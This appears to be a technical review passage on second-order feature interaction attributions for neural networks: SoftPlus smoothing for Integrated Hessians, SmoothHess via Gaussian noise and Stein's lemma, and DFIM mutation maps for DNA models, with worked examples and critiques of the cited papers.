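The sharpness β controls how closely SoftPlus follows ReLU. The two functions differ most at z = 0, where SoftPlus is (ln 2)/β instead of 0. SoftPlus has a slope that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and a second derivative that is a bump of height β/4 and area 1. As β grows, the bump approaches the Dirac delta.

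Janizek and colleagues print the SoftPlus formula with exp(−βz) in both the main text and the appendix. That function approximates ReLU(−z), so a program that used it would turn units on when they should be off.

The replacement needs no retraining:

1. Copy the trained network and keep all its weights.
2. Replace every ReLU in the copy with SoftPlus.
3. Compute the IH matrix of the copy.
4. Check that the cells sum to the copy's change in output, and compare the copy's outputs with those of the original network.

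In *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025) use the same replacement to study how features act and interact across a data set. They restore the original activation functions after the analysis and note that predictions may shift slightly while SoftPlus is in place.

For the single unit, the IH matrix approaches the correct one as β grows:

| β | Largest gap between SoftPlus and ReLU | Peak second derivative | Pair entry | Self term |
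|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.059 | 0.441 |
| 5 | 0.139 | 1.25 | 0.156 | 0.344 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 2.5 | 0.169 | 0.331 |
| 20 | 0.035 | 5 | 0.172 | 0.328 |
| ReLU, exact | 0 | – | 0.173 | 0.327 |

As β grows, the Hessian at a single input goes to zero away from the kinks and to infinity on them. IH still converges because it integrates over the whole bump in the second derivative around each kink, and the bump's area stays the same.

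### How many path points a sharp SoftPlus needs

A larger β makes the bump narrower and therefore easier to miss. With β = 10, ten midpoints on the path give a pair entry of 0.169 for the single unit, which is correct to three decimals. With β = 100, the correct value is 0.173, but the same ten midpoints all miss the bump and give 0.0003. Eleven midpoints give 0.79, because one lands exactly on the peak.

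Janizek and colleagues prove a bound for a network with a single SoftPlus unit and d input features. To keep the error below ε, the number of path points has to grow no faster than

d · β² / ε

The constant in front depends on the weights and the length of the path. The proof bounds the integral between a sum that uses the lower end of each interval and a sum that uses the upper end. The gap between the sums depends on how much the second derivative changes along the path, and therefore on the third derivative. For SoftPlus, the third derivative is at most β²/(6√3), which explains the factor β². The same argument for IG uses the second derivative, which is at most β/4, and gives a bound of d · β / ε.

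(The printed proof loses a factor of 1/k, where k is the number of intervals for each integral. Without this factor, the error bound wouldn't shrink as k grows. Restoring it gives the stated result.)

The number of points actually needed can grow more slowly than the bound. For the single unit, the width of the bump is proportional to 1/β, so 100 midpoints at β = 100 are about as accurate as 10 midpoints at β = 10. The number needed here therefore grows in proportion to β rather than β².

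The theorem covers only one unit, so Janizek and colleagues also tested two deeper networks, with 5 and 10 hidden layers of 50 units each. They gave the networks random weights and explained 10 random inputs with 100 features each. Keeping the weights fixed, they set β to 1, 5, 10 and 20 and measured the completeness error with up to 200 path points. The error fell faster for smaller β, and the effect was stronger in the deeper network.

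These networks were untrained, so a trained model may need a different number of points. The test also measured only how quickly the calculation converges for the smoothed network, so a low β could do well on it and still give a matrix that differs greatly from the ReLU network's.

### Choosing β

The choice of β is a trade-off between these two kinds of error. A higher β makes the explained function closer to the original network but requires more path points.

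Janizek and colleagues cite Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, as proof that the replacement barely changes a network's outputs and first-order attributions, but that paper supports a weaker claim. Its experiments show that the gradients of an image classifier change little when β is large. Its theorem covers only a single unit, for which the SoftPlus gradient equals the ReLU gradient averaged over random noise in the input. Neither result concerns second derivatives.

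The 2019 experiments also show that the right β depends on the network. The researchers searched for small changes to an image that would alter its explanation, which required second derivatives. For most networks they raised β from 10 to 100 during the search. For DenseNet-121 they raised it from 30 to 300, because the gradients at lower values did not resemble those of the ReLU network. To make explanations harder to manipulate, they instead recommend a β of about 1, which smooths out much of the network's detail.

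Torop and colleagues tried more than 100 values of β on three image data sets. For each value, they used the gradient and Hessian of the smoothed network to predict the original network's output near an input, then selected the β with the smallest error. The best values for class logits were:

| Distance from the input | Handwritten digits (MNIST), 5-layer network | Clothing (FMNIST), 5-layer network | Colour photographs (CIFAR-10), ResNet-18 |
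|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 400 | 350 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 160 | 6 |
| 1 | 95 | 75 | 3.5 |

The best β roughly halves when the distance doubles. Torop and colleagues describe the two as approximately proportional, but their values show an inverse relationship. They measured predictions around a single input, whereas IH follows a long path, so these values aren't recommendations for IH. The results still show that a default such as β = 10 can be far too low for one network and reasonable for another.

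The reason is partly that the match between SoftPlus and ReLU depends on β multiplied by the typical size of the sums that enter a unit, and that size differs between networks and between layers. If the sums are ten times larger, SoftPlus with the same β follows ReLU ten times more closely relative to those sums. SmoothHess, covered in the next section, smooths the network's output instead of smoothing each unit separately.

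Comparing outputs and IG scores can rule out some values of β that are too low, but not all of them. In the single-unit example, β = 1 gives an output change of exactly 1 and IG scores of exactly 1/2, the same as ReLU, but the pair entry is only a third of the correct value. A better test is to keep doubling both β and the number of path points until the pair entries stop changing.

Training the network with SoftPlus from the start avoids the trade-off, because the smooth network is then the model people use. Janizek and colleagues did this for their heart disease model. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) also recommend training with smooth activation functions, which makes explanations less sensitive to small changes in the input. However, smooth networks may take longer to train. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) reports that ReLU networks typically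 converge faster.

### Max-pooling and softmax

Replacing ReLU doesn't remove every kink. Max-pooling, which image networks often use to shrink their internal representations, keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. It is piecewise linear too, as its formula for two values shows:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

Since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), replacing the ReLU with SoftPlus gives a smooth approximation of the maximum, (1/β) · ln(exp(βa) + exp(βb)). Larger groups need one more exponential for each additional value. For n equal values, the approximation exceeds the true maximum by (ln n)/β. The smaller film-review network of Janizek and colleagues contains max-pooling, but they describe a replacement only for ReLU. The pair scores for this network may therefore leave out interactions that arise in the pooling layers.

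Explaining the largest logit can introduce another kink, because the class with the largest logit may change along the path. Choosing the class once, at the input, and explaining its logit along the whole path avoids this kink.

Softmax, which converts logits into probabilities, is a smooth, curved function, so the probabilities of a ReLU network have nonzero second derivatives even though its logits do not. The resulting Hessian looks plausible, but its curvature comes only from the softmax.

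For two classes, the softmax can be written as p = 1/(1 + exp(−f)), where f is the difference between the logits. If f is again the single unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the probability rises from 0.5 at (0,0) to 0.731 at (1,1).

| | Pair entry | Sum of all cells |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the softmax only | −0.004 | 0.058 |
| Softmax and kink | 0.039 | 0.231 |

If the calculation omits the ReLU's kink, even the sign of the interaction is wrong. The softmax flattens as f grows, which produces a small negative interaction, while the kink produces a larger positive one. The completeness check detects this error, but checking only that the Hessian is nonzero does not.

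Torop and colleagues used the Hessian of softmax probabilities, without any smoothing, together with the gradient to find small changes to an image that would make a network misclassify it. Adding the Hessian generally made the changes more effective than using the gradient alone. However, gradients averaged over random noise, with no Hessian, did better in every setting except the easiest, which used the smallest changes to handwritten digits. The curvature of the softmax is therefore informative, but it misses much of how the network responds to changes in its input.

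The same problem affects networks that combine ReLU with smooth components. In a transformer, for example, the attention layers contain products and softmax functions, which have nonzero second derivatives. If its other layers use ReLU, the Hessian includes the interactions from attention but omits those from ReLU's kinks.

### Activations that need no replacement

Networks with the following activation functions can use the IH formulas directly, provided that their other components are smooth too:

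- **GELU**, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z
- **SiLU**, also called Swish, which multiplies z by 1/(1 + exp(−z))
- **tanh** and the sigmoid, which level off at both ends

Most modern transformers use GELU or SiLU. DistilBERT uses GELU, so Janizek and colleagues did not have to modify it. Among open-weight language models released up to 2025, the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families use SiLU, and the Gemma family uses GELU. Some transformers use the square of ReLU instead. Its slope has no jump, so its second derivative has no spike and the formulas still work.

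Smooth activations don't guarantee a smooth network. Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. When the router's selection changes along the path, the output can jump. Integrating the derivatives leaves out this jump, so even the IG scores may not add up to the change in output.

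## Smoothing the network's output with Gaussian noise

Torop and colleagues' SmoothHess smooths a ReLU network's output without changing the network itself, so max-pooling and other non-smooth operations need no special treatment.

### Averaging before differentiating

Let δ be a vector of random noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every feature. The smoothed output is the expected output of the network when this noise is added to the input:

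f_σ(x) = E[f(x + δ)]

SmoothHess is the Hessian of f_σ, the network's output averaged over Gaussian noise added to the input. This averaging produces a curved function with a nonzero Hessian. Averaging the network's Hessians over the noisy inputs instead would give zero, because a ReLU network has a zero Hessian at almost every input.

A single ReLU shows the difference. If the noise in its input z has standard deviation τ, the average output is

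E[ReLU(z + noise)] = z·Φ(z/τ) + τ·φ(z/τ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable and φ is its density. *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026) uses this formula and confirms it by simulation. The second derivative of the average is φ(z/τ)/τ, which is the density of the noise at the kink. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) gives the same result for other noise distributions.

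### Stein's lemma

For a whole network there is no such closed formula, so SmoothHess needs an estimate from samples. The estimate relies on Stein's lemma, which replaces a derivative with a multiplication by the noise. With one feature, the slope of the normal density q is −(δ/σ²)·q(δ), and integration by parts gives

E[g'(x + δ)] = E[(δ/σ²) · g(x + δ)]

Integration by parts fails if g is a slope of a ReLU network, with g' a second derivative, because the slopes jump at the kinks. The left side is then zero, but the right side generally isn't.

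Torop and colleagues prove that the right side is nevertheless the quantity they want, the Hessian of the smoothed output. To see why, start from the slope of f_σ in feature j, which is the average slope of the network, and write it as an integral over noisy inputs z:

∂f_σ/∂xⱼ (x) = ∫ ∂f/∂xⱼ (z) · q(z − x) dz

Here x appears only in the density, which is smooth. Differentiating in xᵢ therefore never touches the jumps in the network's slopes. It multiplies the density by (zᵢ − xᵢ)/σ², and zᵢ − xᵢ is the noise δᵢ, so

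∂²f_σ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x) = E[(δᵢ/σ²) · ∂f/∂xⱼ (x + δ)]

For noise with a general covariance matrix Σ (the symbol does not mean a sum here), the whole matrix is

E[Σ⁻¹δ · ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ]

The result holds for any Lipschitz function, meaning one whose rate of change has an upper limit. Logits, softmax probabilities and single neurons inside a ReLU network all qualify.

The formula can also be read as a linear regression. If the noise is independent across features and has the same variance in each, every cell is the covariance between δᵢ and the slope in xⱼ, divided by the variance of δᵢ. This is the coefficient on δᵢ in a least-squares regression that predicts the slope in xⱼ from the noise in xᵢ. The cell is positive if the slope in xⱼ tends to be higher where xᵢ is higher.

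Lei, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian smoothing-based zeroth-order method for Goldstein second-order stationarity*, prove the same formula for functions with Lipschitz gradients. Their theorem covers x², which is not Lipschitz, but not ReLU networks. They also give a version that needs only outputs. For a pair, it is

∂²f_σ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x) = E[f(x + δ) · δᵢδⱼ/σ⁴]

This version also works if the output jumps, as when the router in a mixture of experts switches to different experts. The gradient formula would omit the jump. However, this version has more sampling noise.

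The obvious way to estimate the matrix from second differences along random directions is simpler but biased, even for a quadratic function, as *A Formal Kinetic Theory for Zeroth-Order Newton Dynamics* (2026) shows. On average, it doubles the pair entries and adds the sum of the diagonal to every diagonal cell.

### The procedure

With equal noise in every feature, the calculation is:

1. Choose the output f and the noise level σ.
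2. Draw noise vectors δ, and for each one also use −δ.
3. Compute the gradient of f at x + δ for every noise vector.
4. For each vector, multiply δᵢ/σ² by the slope in xⱼ to fill cell (i, j). Average these matrices over all the vectors.
5. Average the result with its transpose, so that the two cells of each pair are equal.

Step 5 is necessary because a finite sample gives slightly different values for (i, j) and (j, i). The algorithm Torop and colleagues printed adds the transpose without dividing by two, which doubles every entry, but their formula in the main text is correct.

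Step 2 is optional, but Torop and colleagues found that it can speed up convergence. If the network is linear around the input, x + δ and x − δ have the same gradient, so their contributions cancel exactly. Without the pairing, they cancel only on average.

The single unit from the previous section, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), shows how much this helps. At (1,1) with σ = 0.5, the correct entry is 0.208. The standard error is 0.037 with a thousand gradients at independent noise vectors, 0.022 with 500 opposite pairs, and 0.19 with a thousand outputs in the gradient-free formula. With σ = 0.1, the correct entry is practically zero. Independent vectors still have a standard error of 0.22, while the estimate from opposite pairs is zero in practically every sample.

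Each gradient takes about as much time as evaluating the network, up to a constant factor, and the software can process many noisy inputs at once. The method doesn't require second derivatives. Averaging the gradients alone gives SmoothGrad, an older single-feature method, with almost no extra computation. SmoothGrad is the gradient of the same smoothed output, so SmoothGrad and the matrix together describe that output's slope and curvature at the input. The matrix still has a cell for every pair, so large inputs require a lot of computing resources.

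Torop and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed to keep the error within a chosen limit. The bound grows in proportion to the number of features and quadruples when the error limit is halved. Requiring more certainty adds comparatively few samples. Because the bound contains unknown constants that depend on the network and the noise, a user cannot calculate from it how many samples to take. In practice, a user can check the estimate by repeating the calculation with new noise.

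### The noise level decides which interactions exist

In the single-unit example, the noise in x₁ + x₂ has variance 2σ², and the input (1,1) lies 1 above the kink. The pair entry is therefore the density at 1 of a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2σ²:

| σ | Pair entry at (1,1) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00000000004 |
| 0.25 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 0.208 |
| 0.71 | 0.242 |
| 1 | 0.220 |
| 2 | 0.132 |

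At σ = 0.1, almost no noisy input crosses the kink, so the features do not interact. The entry is largest when σ is 0.71, the distance from the input to the kink. Above that, the noise spreads over a wide area where the kink matters less.

For a smooth function, the smoothed Hessian differs from the original by an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to σ². *A Formal Kinetic Theory for Zeroth-Order Newton Dynamics* separates this smoothing bias from random sampling error. A ReLU network has no informative Hessian to recover, so the choice of σ helps define what is being measured, which is how the features interact within that distance of the input.

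Torop and colleagues suggest a rule for choosing it. With many features, the length of a noise vector is almost always close to σ√d. To study a neighbourhood of radius ε, the user therefore sets

σ = ε/√d

An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so a radius of 0.25 gives σ = 0.25/28 ≈ 0.009. One passage in the paper gives ε/√d as the variance instead of the standard deviation. Noise with that variance would have a length of about 2.6 for the same image.

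The rule assumes that all features are on the same scale. If a table contains age in years and a blood measurement between 0 and 1, the user should standardise the features or give each its own variance in Σ.

Even the sign of an interaction can depend on the noise level. Torop and colleagues trained a small network on two features with the label x₁x₂ within a distance of 1.2 from the origin and −5x₁x₂ beyond it. Within 0.6 of the origin, the label also included the term ½x₁². At the origin, SmoothHess's estimate of the interaction was about 1 at low noise and started to fall towards −5 at about σ = 0.3. The diagonal entry for x₁ fell from 1 to 0 at a smaller σ, as expected, because the ½x₁² term applied to a smaller region. The Hessian of the SoftPlus network did not reproduce this pattern at any β.

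Applying the gradient-free formula to the labels gives a pair entry of 0.92 at σ = 0.3, zero at about σ = 0.4 and −1.70 at σ = 0.5. A user who tried only σ = 0.4 would conclude that the features do not interact at the origin. Calculating the matrix at several noise levels avoids this mistake.

### Four quadrants

Another experiment tested whether the methods treat all directions around an input equally. In the Four Quadrant data set, the label is K·x₁x₂, where K is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. Torop and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network until it had nearly memorised these labels, then measured the interaction at the origin, where the quadrants meet. The four values of K average 2.5.

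SmoothHess gave roughly 2.5 at every noise level from about σ = 0.06 to σ = 1. Below that range, it picked up small irregularities in the network. As β varied from 0.1 to 10,000, the SoftPlus Hessian gave 2.5 only briefly, between about 100 and 3,000.

This is because the same β in SoftPlus smooths some units over much longer distances in the input than others, whereas SmoothHess smooths every kink with the same input noise.

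The experiment somewhat favours SmoothHess, because the method's noise is symmetric and the target is a symmetric average. For the exact labels, SmoothHess equals 2.5 at every noise level by construction. The result shows that SoftPlus lacks this symmetry, but not that an equal average is always the best description of an interaction.

### Predicting the network nearby

Torop and colleagues also compared the methods on image classifiers, where the true interactions are unknown. They used the same prediction test as for selecting β, with each method's gradient G and Hessian H and a nearby input x + v:

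f(x) + G·v + ½ vᵀHv

The score was the mean squared error over random points within a given radius. The tests covered three image data sets, two kinds of output (a class logit and an internal neuron) and three radii, making 18 settings. SmoothHess combined with SmoothGrad had the smallest error in all of them. For the logits of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the errors were:

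| Prediction based on | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothHess and SmoothGrad | 0.00098 | 0.022 | 0.12 |
| SoftPlus Hessian and gradient | 0.0021 | 0.033 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad only | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.49 |
| SoftPlus gradient only | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.52 |
| The network's own gradient | 0.30 | 1.2 | 5.0 |

The two smoothed gradients do about equally well without a Hessian, so the advantage of SmoothHess comes mainly from the second-order part. SmoothHess also needed less tuning than SoftPlus, because Torop and colleagues tried only three noise levels (0.5, 0.75 and 1 times ε/√d), and 0.75 performed best every time.

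The size of the advantage varies widely. For the CIFAR-10 neuron at radius 0.25, the SoftPlus error was about 14 times larger than the SmoothHess error, but for the MNIST neuron it was only about 10% larger. The standard deviation of the SmoothHess error over the 100 CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.25 was 0.0047, almost five times its mean, so a few difficult images strongly influence the averages. A much larger network, ResNet-101, gave a clearer result, with errors of 0.00013 for SmoothHess and 0.00037 for SoftPlus at the same radius.

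This test measures local fit, which SmoothHess is designed to achieve. It does not measure how well a matrix explains how the prediction arose from a baseline, so it cannot rank SmoothHess against Integrated Hessians (IH). The error depends on both the diagonal and the pair entries, and the experiment doesn't separate their contributions.

Finding small changes that make the network misclassify an image was a harder test. Attacks based on SmoothHess were the strongest or tied for strongest in 14 of 15 settings, but they lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points more than attacks based on SmoothGrad alone. SmoothGrad did better when the changes to CIFAR-10 images were largest. The network then classified no images correctly, compared with 4.5% for SmoothHess. The best noise levels for attacks on MNIST were several times higher than ε/√d, so the rule does not suit every purpose.

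Torop and colleagues trained a network to predict how much air patients can exhale in one second, using recordings interrupted by coughing. For one patient, the first half-second interacted most strongly with the moments when a cough stopped the flow of air. In a network with narrower convolution filters, which combine only nearby time points, the interactions were limited to time points closer together. This is expected with narrower filters, although the example covers only a couple of recordings.

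Most of the evidence for SmoothHess still comes from its original paper. Najafi and colleagues suggest it as an alternative to SoftPlus in their framework but do not test it there.

### How the question differs from Integrated Hessians

SmoothHess needs no baseline, and its cells do not add up to a change in output. A pair entry is a rate: changing feature i by a and feature j by b changes the smoothed output by about a·b times the entry, beyond their separate effects. IH instead divides the change since the baseline. For the single unit with a baseline of (0,0), the two methods disagree in both directions:

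| Input | Output change | IH pair entry | SmoothHess pair entry, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0.542 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.173 | 0.208 |
| (3, 3) | 5 | 0.448 | practically 0 |

At (0.4, 0.4), the unit is still off. The path from the baseline does not reach the kink, so IH has no change in output to divide between the features, but a slightly larger input would cross the kink. At (3, 3), the input is well past the kink, and small changes to the features no longer interact, although the interaction helped to produce the output of 5.

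Because SmoothHess doesn't satisfy completeness, it also has no built-in check for errors. Testing the program on a single unit with a known answer catches mistakes such as a missing division by two in step 5.

IH can be combined with SmoothHess because IH requires only a function with continuous second derivatives, such as f_σ. Estimating SmoothHess at each point on the path and applying the IH weights would give a matrix whose cells sum to the change in the smoothed output. For the single unit at (1,1), σ = 0.1 would give a pair entry of 0.171, close to the exact 0.173. However, each path point would need its own noise samples.

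### Other ways around the zero Hessian

Training with a smooth activation from the start also avoids the problem. Torop and colleagues cite work by Lerman and colleagues that did this for regression networks, using GELU. Retraining this way does not help explain a ReLU network already in use, since the retrained network may have learned different interactions.

Smooth functions other than SoftPlus can also replace ReLU after training. Torop and colleagues tried Swish, which generally gave larger prediction errors than SoftPlus. Mehrotra and colleagues found that SoftPlus produced noisy interaction patterns in images and chose another replacement. Their printed formula has the form of a slope. Like ReLU's slope, it approaches 0 on one side and 1 on the other, but it drops from 1 back to 0 at the kink. Automatic differentiation ignores that drop, so the area under the computed second derivative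 is 2 instead of 1. This matters little for their method, which only compares entries with a threshold, but it would distort a matrix whose entries must sum to a particular total.

A third approach trains a second model and differentiates it instead. *Feature Interaction Interpretability* (2020) fits a small network to the original model's outputs on altered copies of an input, then takes the small network's mixed derivatives. In *Second Glance*, Shahid, Rahulamathavan and Dogan (2024) fit a second network to the original model's gradients, so the second network's first derivatives serve as the missing second derivatives.

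They tested this on two datasets, about bank marketing and adult incomes, with five features each. The second network explained 91% and 83% of the variance in the gradients. But a good fit to the gradients doesn't guarantee a good Hessian. The true gradients change in steps, and how steeply the second network rises at each step depends on its architecture and training. Its matrix of derivatives also may not be symmetric.

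To validate the results, Shahid and colleagues compared the signs of their entries with those of SHAP interaction values from a separate tree-based model. The signs agreed in 45.4% of cases for the bank data and 50.4% for the income data. Random signs would agree about half the time, so the comparison does not support the method. Shahid and colleagues present it as confirmation because they put the probability of random signs agreeing this often at only about 0.01%. The comparison does not refute the method either, because the two scores measure different quantities in different models.

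*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea to show the shape of an interaction as well as its strength. It divides a feature's range into intervals and fits an additive model to the feature's local effects in each interval. The fitted curves show how that feature's effect changes with each other feature.

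## Mutating one feature and attributing again

Comparing attributions for two inputs is another way to measure interactions without second derivatives. Greenside and colleagues' method, Deep Feature Interaction Maps (DFIM), does this for networks that take DNA sequences as input. A DNA sequence is a string of the nucleotides A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors bind to short patterns in the sequence, known as motifs, and help control which genes are active.

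DNA suits the method because each position has only four possible values, so a program can try every alternative. The network receives each position as four numbers, with a 1 for the nucleotide present and a 0 for the other three.

### The procedure

DFIM calls the feature that changes the source and the feature whose attribution may respond the target. For one sequence, the steps are:

1. Compute the attribution of every nucleotide in the original sequence.
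2. Replace the nucleotide at the source position with one of the three alternatives, and leave the rest unchanged.
3. Compute the attributions again.
4. For every target position, subtract the new attribution from the original one. The difference is the **feature interaction score**.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other two alternatives, and keep the largest score for each target.
6. Repeat for every source position. The result is a map with a row for each source and a column for each target.

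A positive score means that the target contributed more before the mutation than after it. Step 5 can hide negative interactions because it keeps only the maximum. If the three mutations give −2, −1 and 0.1, the result is 0.1. Greenside and colleagues use absolute values when only the strength of the interaction matters.

To score a whole motif as the target, the program adds up the attributions of its nucleotides before taking the difference. Trying every mutation at every position of a source motif takes too long, so DFIM replaces each position with the average composition of the background. If 46% of the background is G or C, for example, the four inputs at each position become 0.27 for A and T and 0.23 for C and G.

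The significance test compares the scores with those from shuffled sequences, which keep the number of each pair of neighbouring nucleotides but break up the motifs. Greenside and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the shuffled scores, use a threshold of p = 0.05, and correct for the number of tests. A significant score would therefore be unusual in DNA without intact motifs. If the score is a maximum over three mutations, the shuffled scores should be too, because the largest of three random numbers tends to be higher than a single one.

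### Why first derivatives are enough

A backward pass calculates the slopes of the output with respect to all input features at once. Greenside and colleagues used two attribution methods that rely on a backward pass. One multiplies each slope by its input value. The other, DeepLIFT, compares the activity of every unit in the network with its activity for a reference sequence and propagates the differences back to the input. With either method, scoring all targets takes one backward pass per mutation, plus extra passes for any additional reference sequences. A sequence of 1,000 nucleotides needs 3,001 passes, including one for the original. Testing every double mutation directly would take about 4.5 million evaluations of the network.

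DFIM also works on ReLU networks without smoothing. The slopes are constant within each linear region, but a mutation is a large step that usually moves the input to a region with different slopes.

### The edge and the diagonal

DFIM is closely related to Integrated Hessians (IH) when the attribution method is Integrated Gradients (IG) and the mutation returns the source to its baseline value. Let Dᵢⱼ be the score for target i and source j:

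Dᵢⱼ = φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x with xⱼ set to xⱼ')

This difference is the integral of the slope of φᵢ in xⱼ while only xⱼ moves. IH integrates the same slope while all features move together:

Dᵢⱼ = Δⱼ · ∫₀¹ ∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ (x with xⱼ set to xⱼ' + tΔⱼ) dt

Γᵢⱼ = Δⱼ · ∫₀¹ ∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ (x' + tΔ) dt

With two features, DFIM follows an edge of the rectangle between baseline and input, and IH follows its diagonal. For the function x₁x₂ with a zero baseline, the attribution to x₁ is φ₁ = x₁x₂/2, so its slope in x₂ is x₁/2. For the input (1, 1), integrating this slope over x₂ from 0 to 1 gives 1/2 along the edge, where x₁ stays at 1, and 1/4 along the diagonal, where x₁ rises from 0 to 1 together with x₂.

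For smooth functions, DFIM can also be written with the mixed derivative. D₁₂ accumulates ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ over the triangle between the baseline, the input and the mutated input (x₁, x₂'). D₂₁ covers the triangle on the other side of the diagonal. Together they fill the rectangle, so for two features

D₁₂ + D₂₁ = the second difference

The completeness of IG gives the same result without second derivatives, so it also holds for ReLU networks. At (1,1) with a zero baseline:

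| Function | D₁₂ | D₂₁ | Second difference | IH pair entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| x₁²x₂ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/9 |
| x₁x₂ − (9/8)x₁²x₂ | −1/4 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 0 |
| (x₁ − x₂)⁴ | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.173 |

DFIM detects the interactions in the third and fourth functions, and IH does not. For a monomial, returning any source to zero removes the target's whole IG score, so Dᵢⱼ is the target's share of the value, mᵢ/|m|. IH multiplies this by the source's share, mⱼ/|m|, so its entry is the same in both directions.

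DFIM does not satisfy completeness. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1,1,1), each of the six scores is 1/3, so they sum to 2, although the output rises by only 1. The excess grows with the number of interacting features, and for a product of ten features the scores sum to 9. A DFIM score therefore measures a change in an attribution and is not a share of the output.

### What a direction means

For x₁²x₂, either mutation reduces the output to zero and removes the other feature's entire attribution. The scores are 2/3 for feature 2's effect on feature 1 and 1/3 for the reverse only because IG gave feature 1 more credit for being squared, so they don't show that feature 2 has the stronger influence.

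This difference disappears when Shapley values are the attribution method. Myerson proved in 1980 that removing player j changes player i's Shapley value by exactly as much as removing i changes j's, and *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (Casajus, Funaki and Huettner, 2025) builds on this theorem. DFIM with exact Shapley values and a return to baseline therefore gives 1/2 in both directions for x₁²x₂. The asymmetry comes from how IG divides credit, so it isn't evidence that one feature controls the other.

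A network's design can also make the measured interactions directional. In *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025) mutate one nucleotide and record how a language model's predictions for the other nucleotides change. Some genomic language models predict each nucleotide only from those before it, so a mutation cannot affect the predictions for earlier positions. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues reduce the resulting artefacts by running such models on both DNA strands and taking the larger score for each pair.

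In *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023) define a different directional score, the influence of one feature when another is present. They apply it to the review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", which their network rated negative. "Surprisingly" had no influence when "worst" was present, but "worst" kept its influence when "surprisingly" was present. The direction describes redundancy, which Masoomi and colleagues distinguish from causal dependence. Their score can also be nonzero when features don't interact. In a two-feature model that outputs x₁, feature 1 has an influence of 1/2 given feature 2 and feature 2 has none given feature 1, while DFIM is zero in both directions.

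The direction of a DFIM score is useful when the question is also directional, as when a genetic variant changes a known position and the user wants to know which motifs it affects. Greenside and colleagues examined variants that alter the binding of five transcription factors. For each variant, they took the largest absolute score within 15 positions. For all five factors, these scores were significantly higher than those of control variants with little effect on binding. In one JUND motif, a variant changing A to G removed the importance of the whole motif, and laboratory measurements had also found weaker binding with G.

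### Is DFIM an approximation of SHAP?

Greenside and colleagues call their score "essentially an efficient approximation of SHAP interaction scores". In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) split the Shapley interaction index equally between the pair's two cells. The index is the Shapley value of feature i with j always present minus its value with j always absent.

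DFIM also compares two attributions of feature i, and DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values. But in DFIM's first attribution, feature j is not fixed as present and takes its own share of the credit. The multilinear extension F shows how much this matters. The Shapley value of i is the average slope of F in zᵢ along the diagonal. Returning j to baseline lowers zⱼ from u to 0, which lowers that slope by u·Mᵢⱼ(u), where Mᵢⱼ is the mixed derivative. In the SHAP calculation, zⱼ falls from 1 to 0, so the slope falls by Mᵢⱼ(u). This gives:

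DFIM with exact Shapley values = ∫₀¹ u · Mᵢⱼ(u) du

SHAP interaction cell = ∫₀¹ ½ · Mᵢⱼ(u) du

The two are equal when Mᵢⱼ is constant, which is always the case with two features. With more features, they can differ considerably:

| Function, all inputs 1, zero baseline | DFIM with exact Shapley values | SHAP interaction cell |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Product of ten features | 1/10 | 1/18 |
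| Majority vote of three features | −1/6 | 0 |

In the majority vote, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3. Removing one feature makes both others necessary and raises their values to 1/2, so DFIM gives a negative interaction where SHAP gives none.

The claim therefore holds exactly when there are two features, the attributions are Shapley values, and the mutation returns a feature to its baseline, but it does not hold in general. DFIM also differs in practice because it uses approximate attributions and replaces a nucleotide with a specific alternative, whereas SHAP averages over the values of absent features.

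### Experiments on DNA networks

Greenside and colleagues first tested DFIM on a simulated task with a known interaction. They generated 60,000 random sequences of 200 base pairs, in three equal sets. Each sequence in the first set contained one or two copies of the motif for the transcription factor ELF1, each in the second contained one or two copies of the SIX5 motif, and each in the third contained one or two copies of each motif. Only sequences in the third set had a positive label. They also added motifs for AP1 and TAL1 to some sequences at random.

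A small convolutional network classified all held-out sequences correctly. Among the motif pairs in positive sequences, only those of ELF1 with SIX5 had high scores, and the vast majority of these pairs were significant after correction. No other pair was significant. Both attribution methods gave this result.

The test shows that DFIM can recover a simple logical "and", but the controls were easy. AP1 and TAL1 did not affect the label, so they were unlikely to have much importance for a mutation to change. A stricter control would have used two motifs that each raised the output independently, because the correct interaction would be zero even though both motifs mattered.

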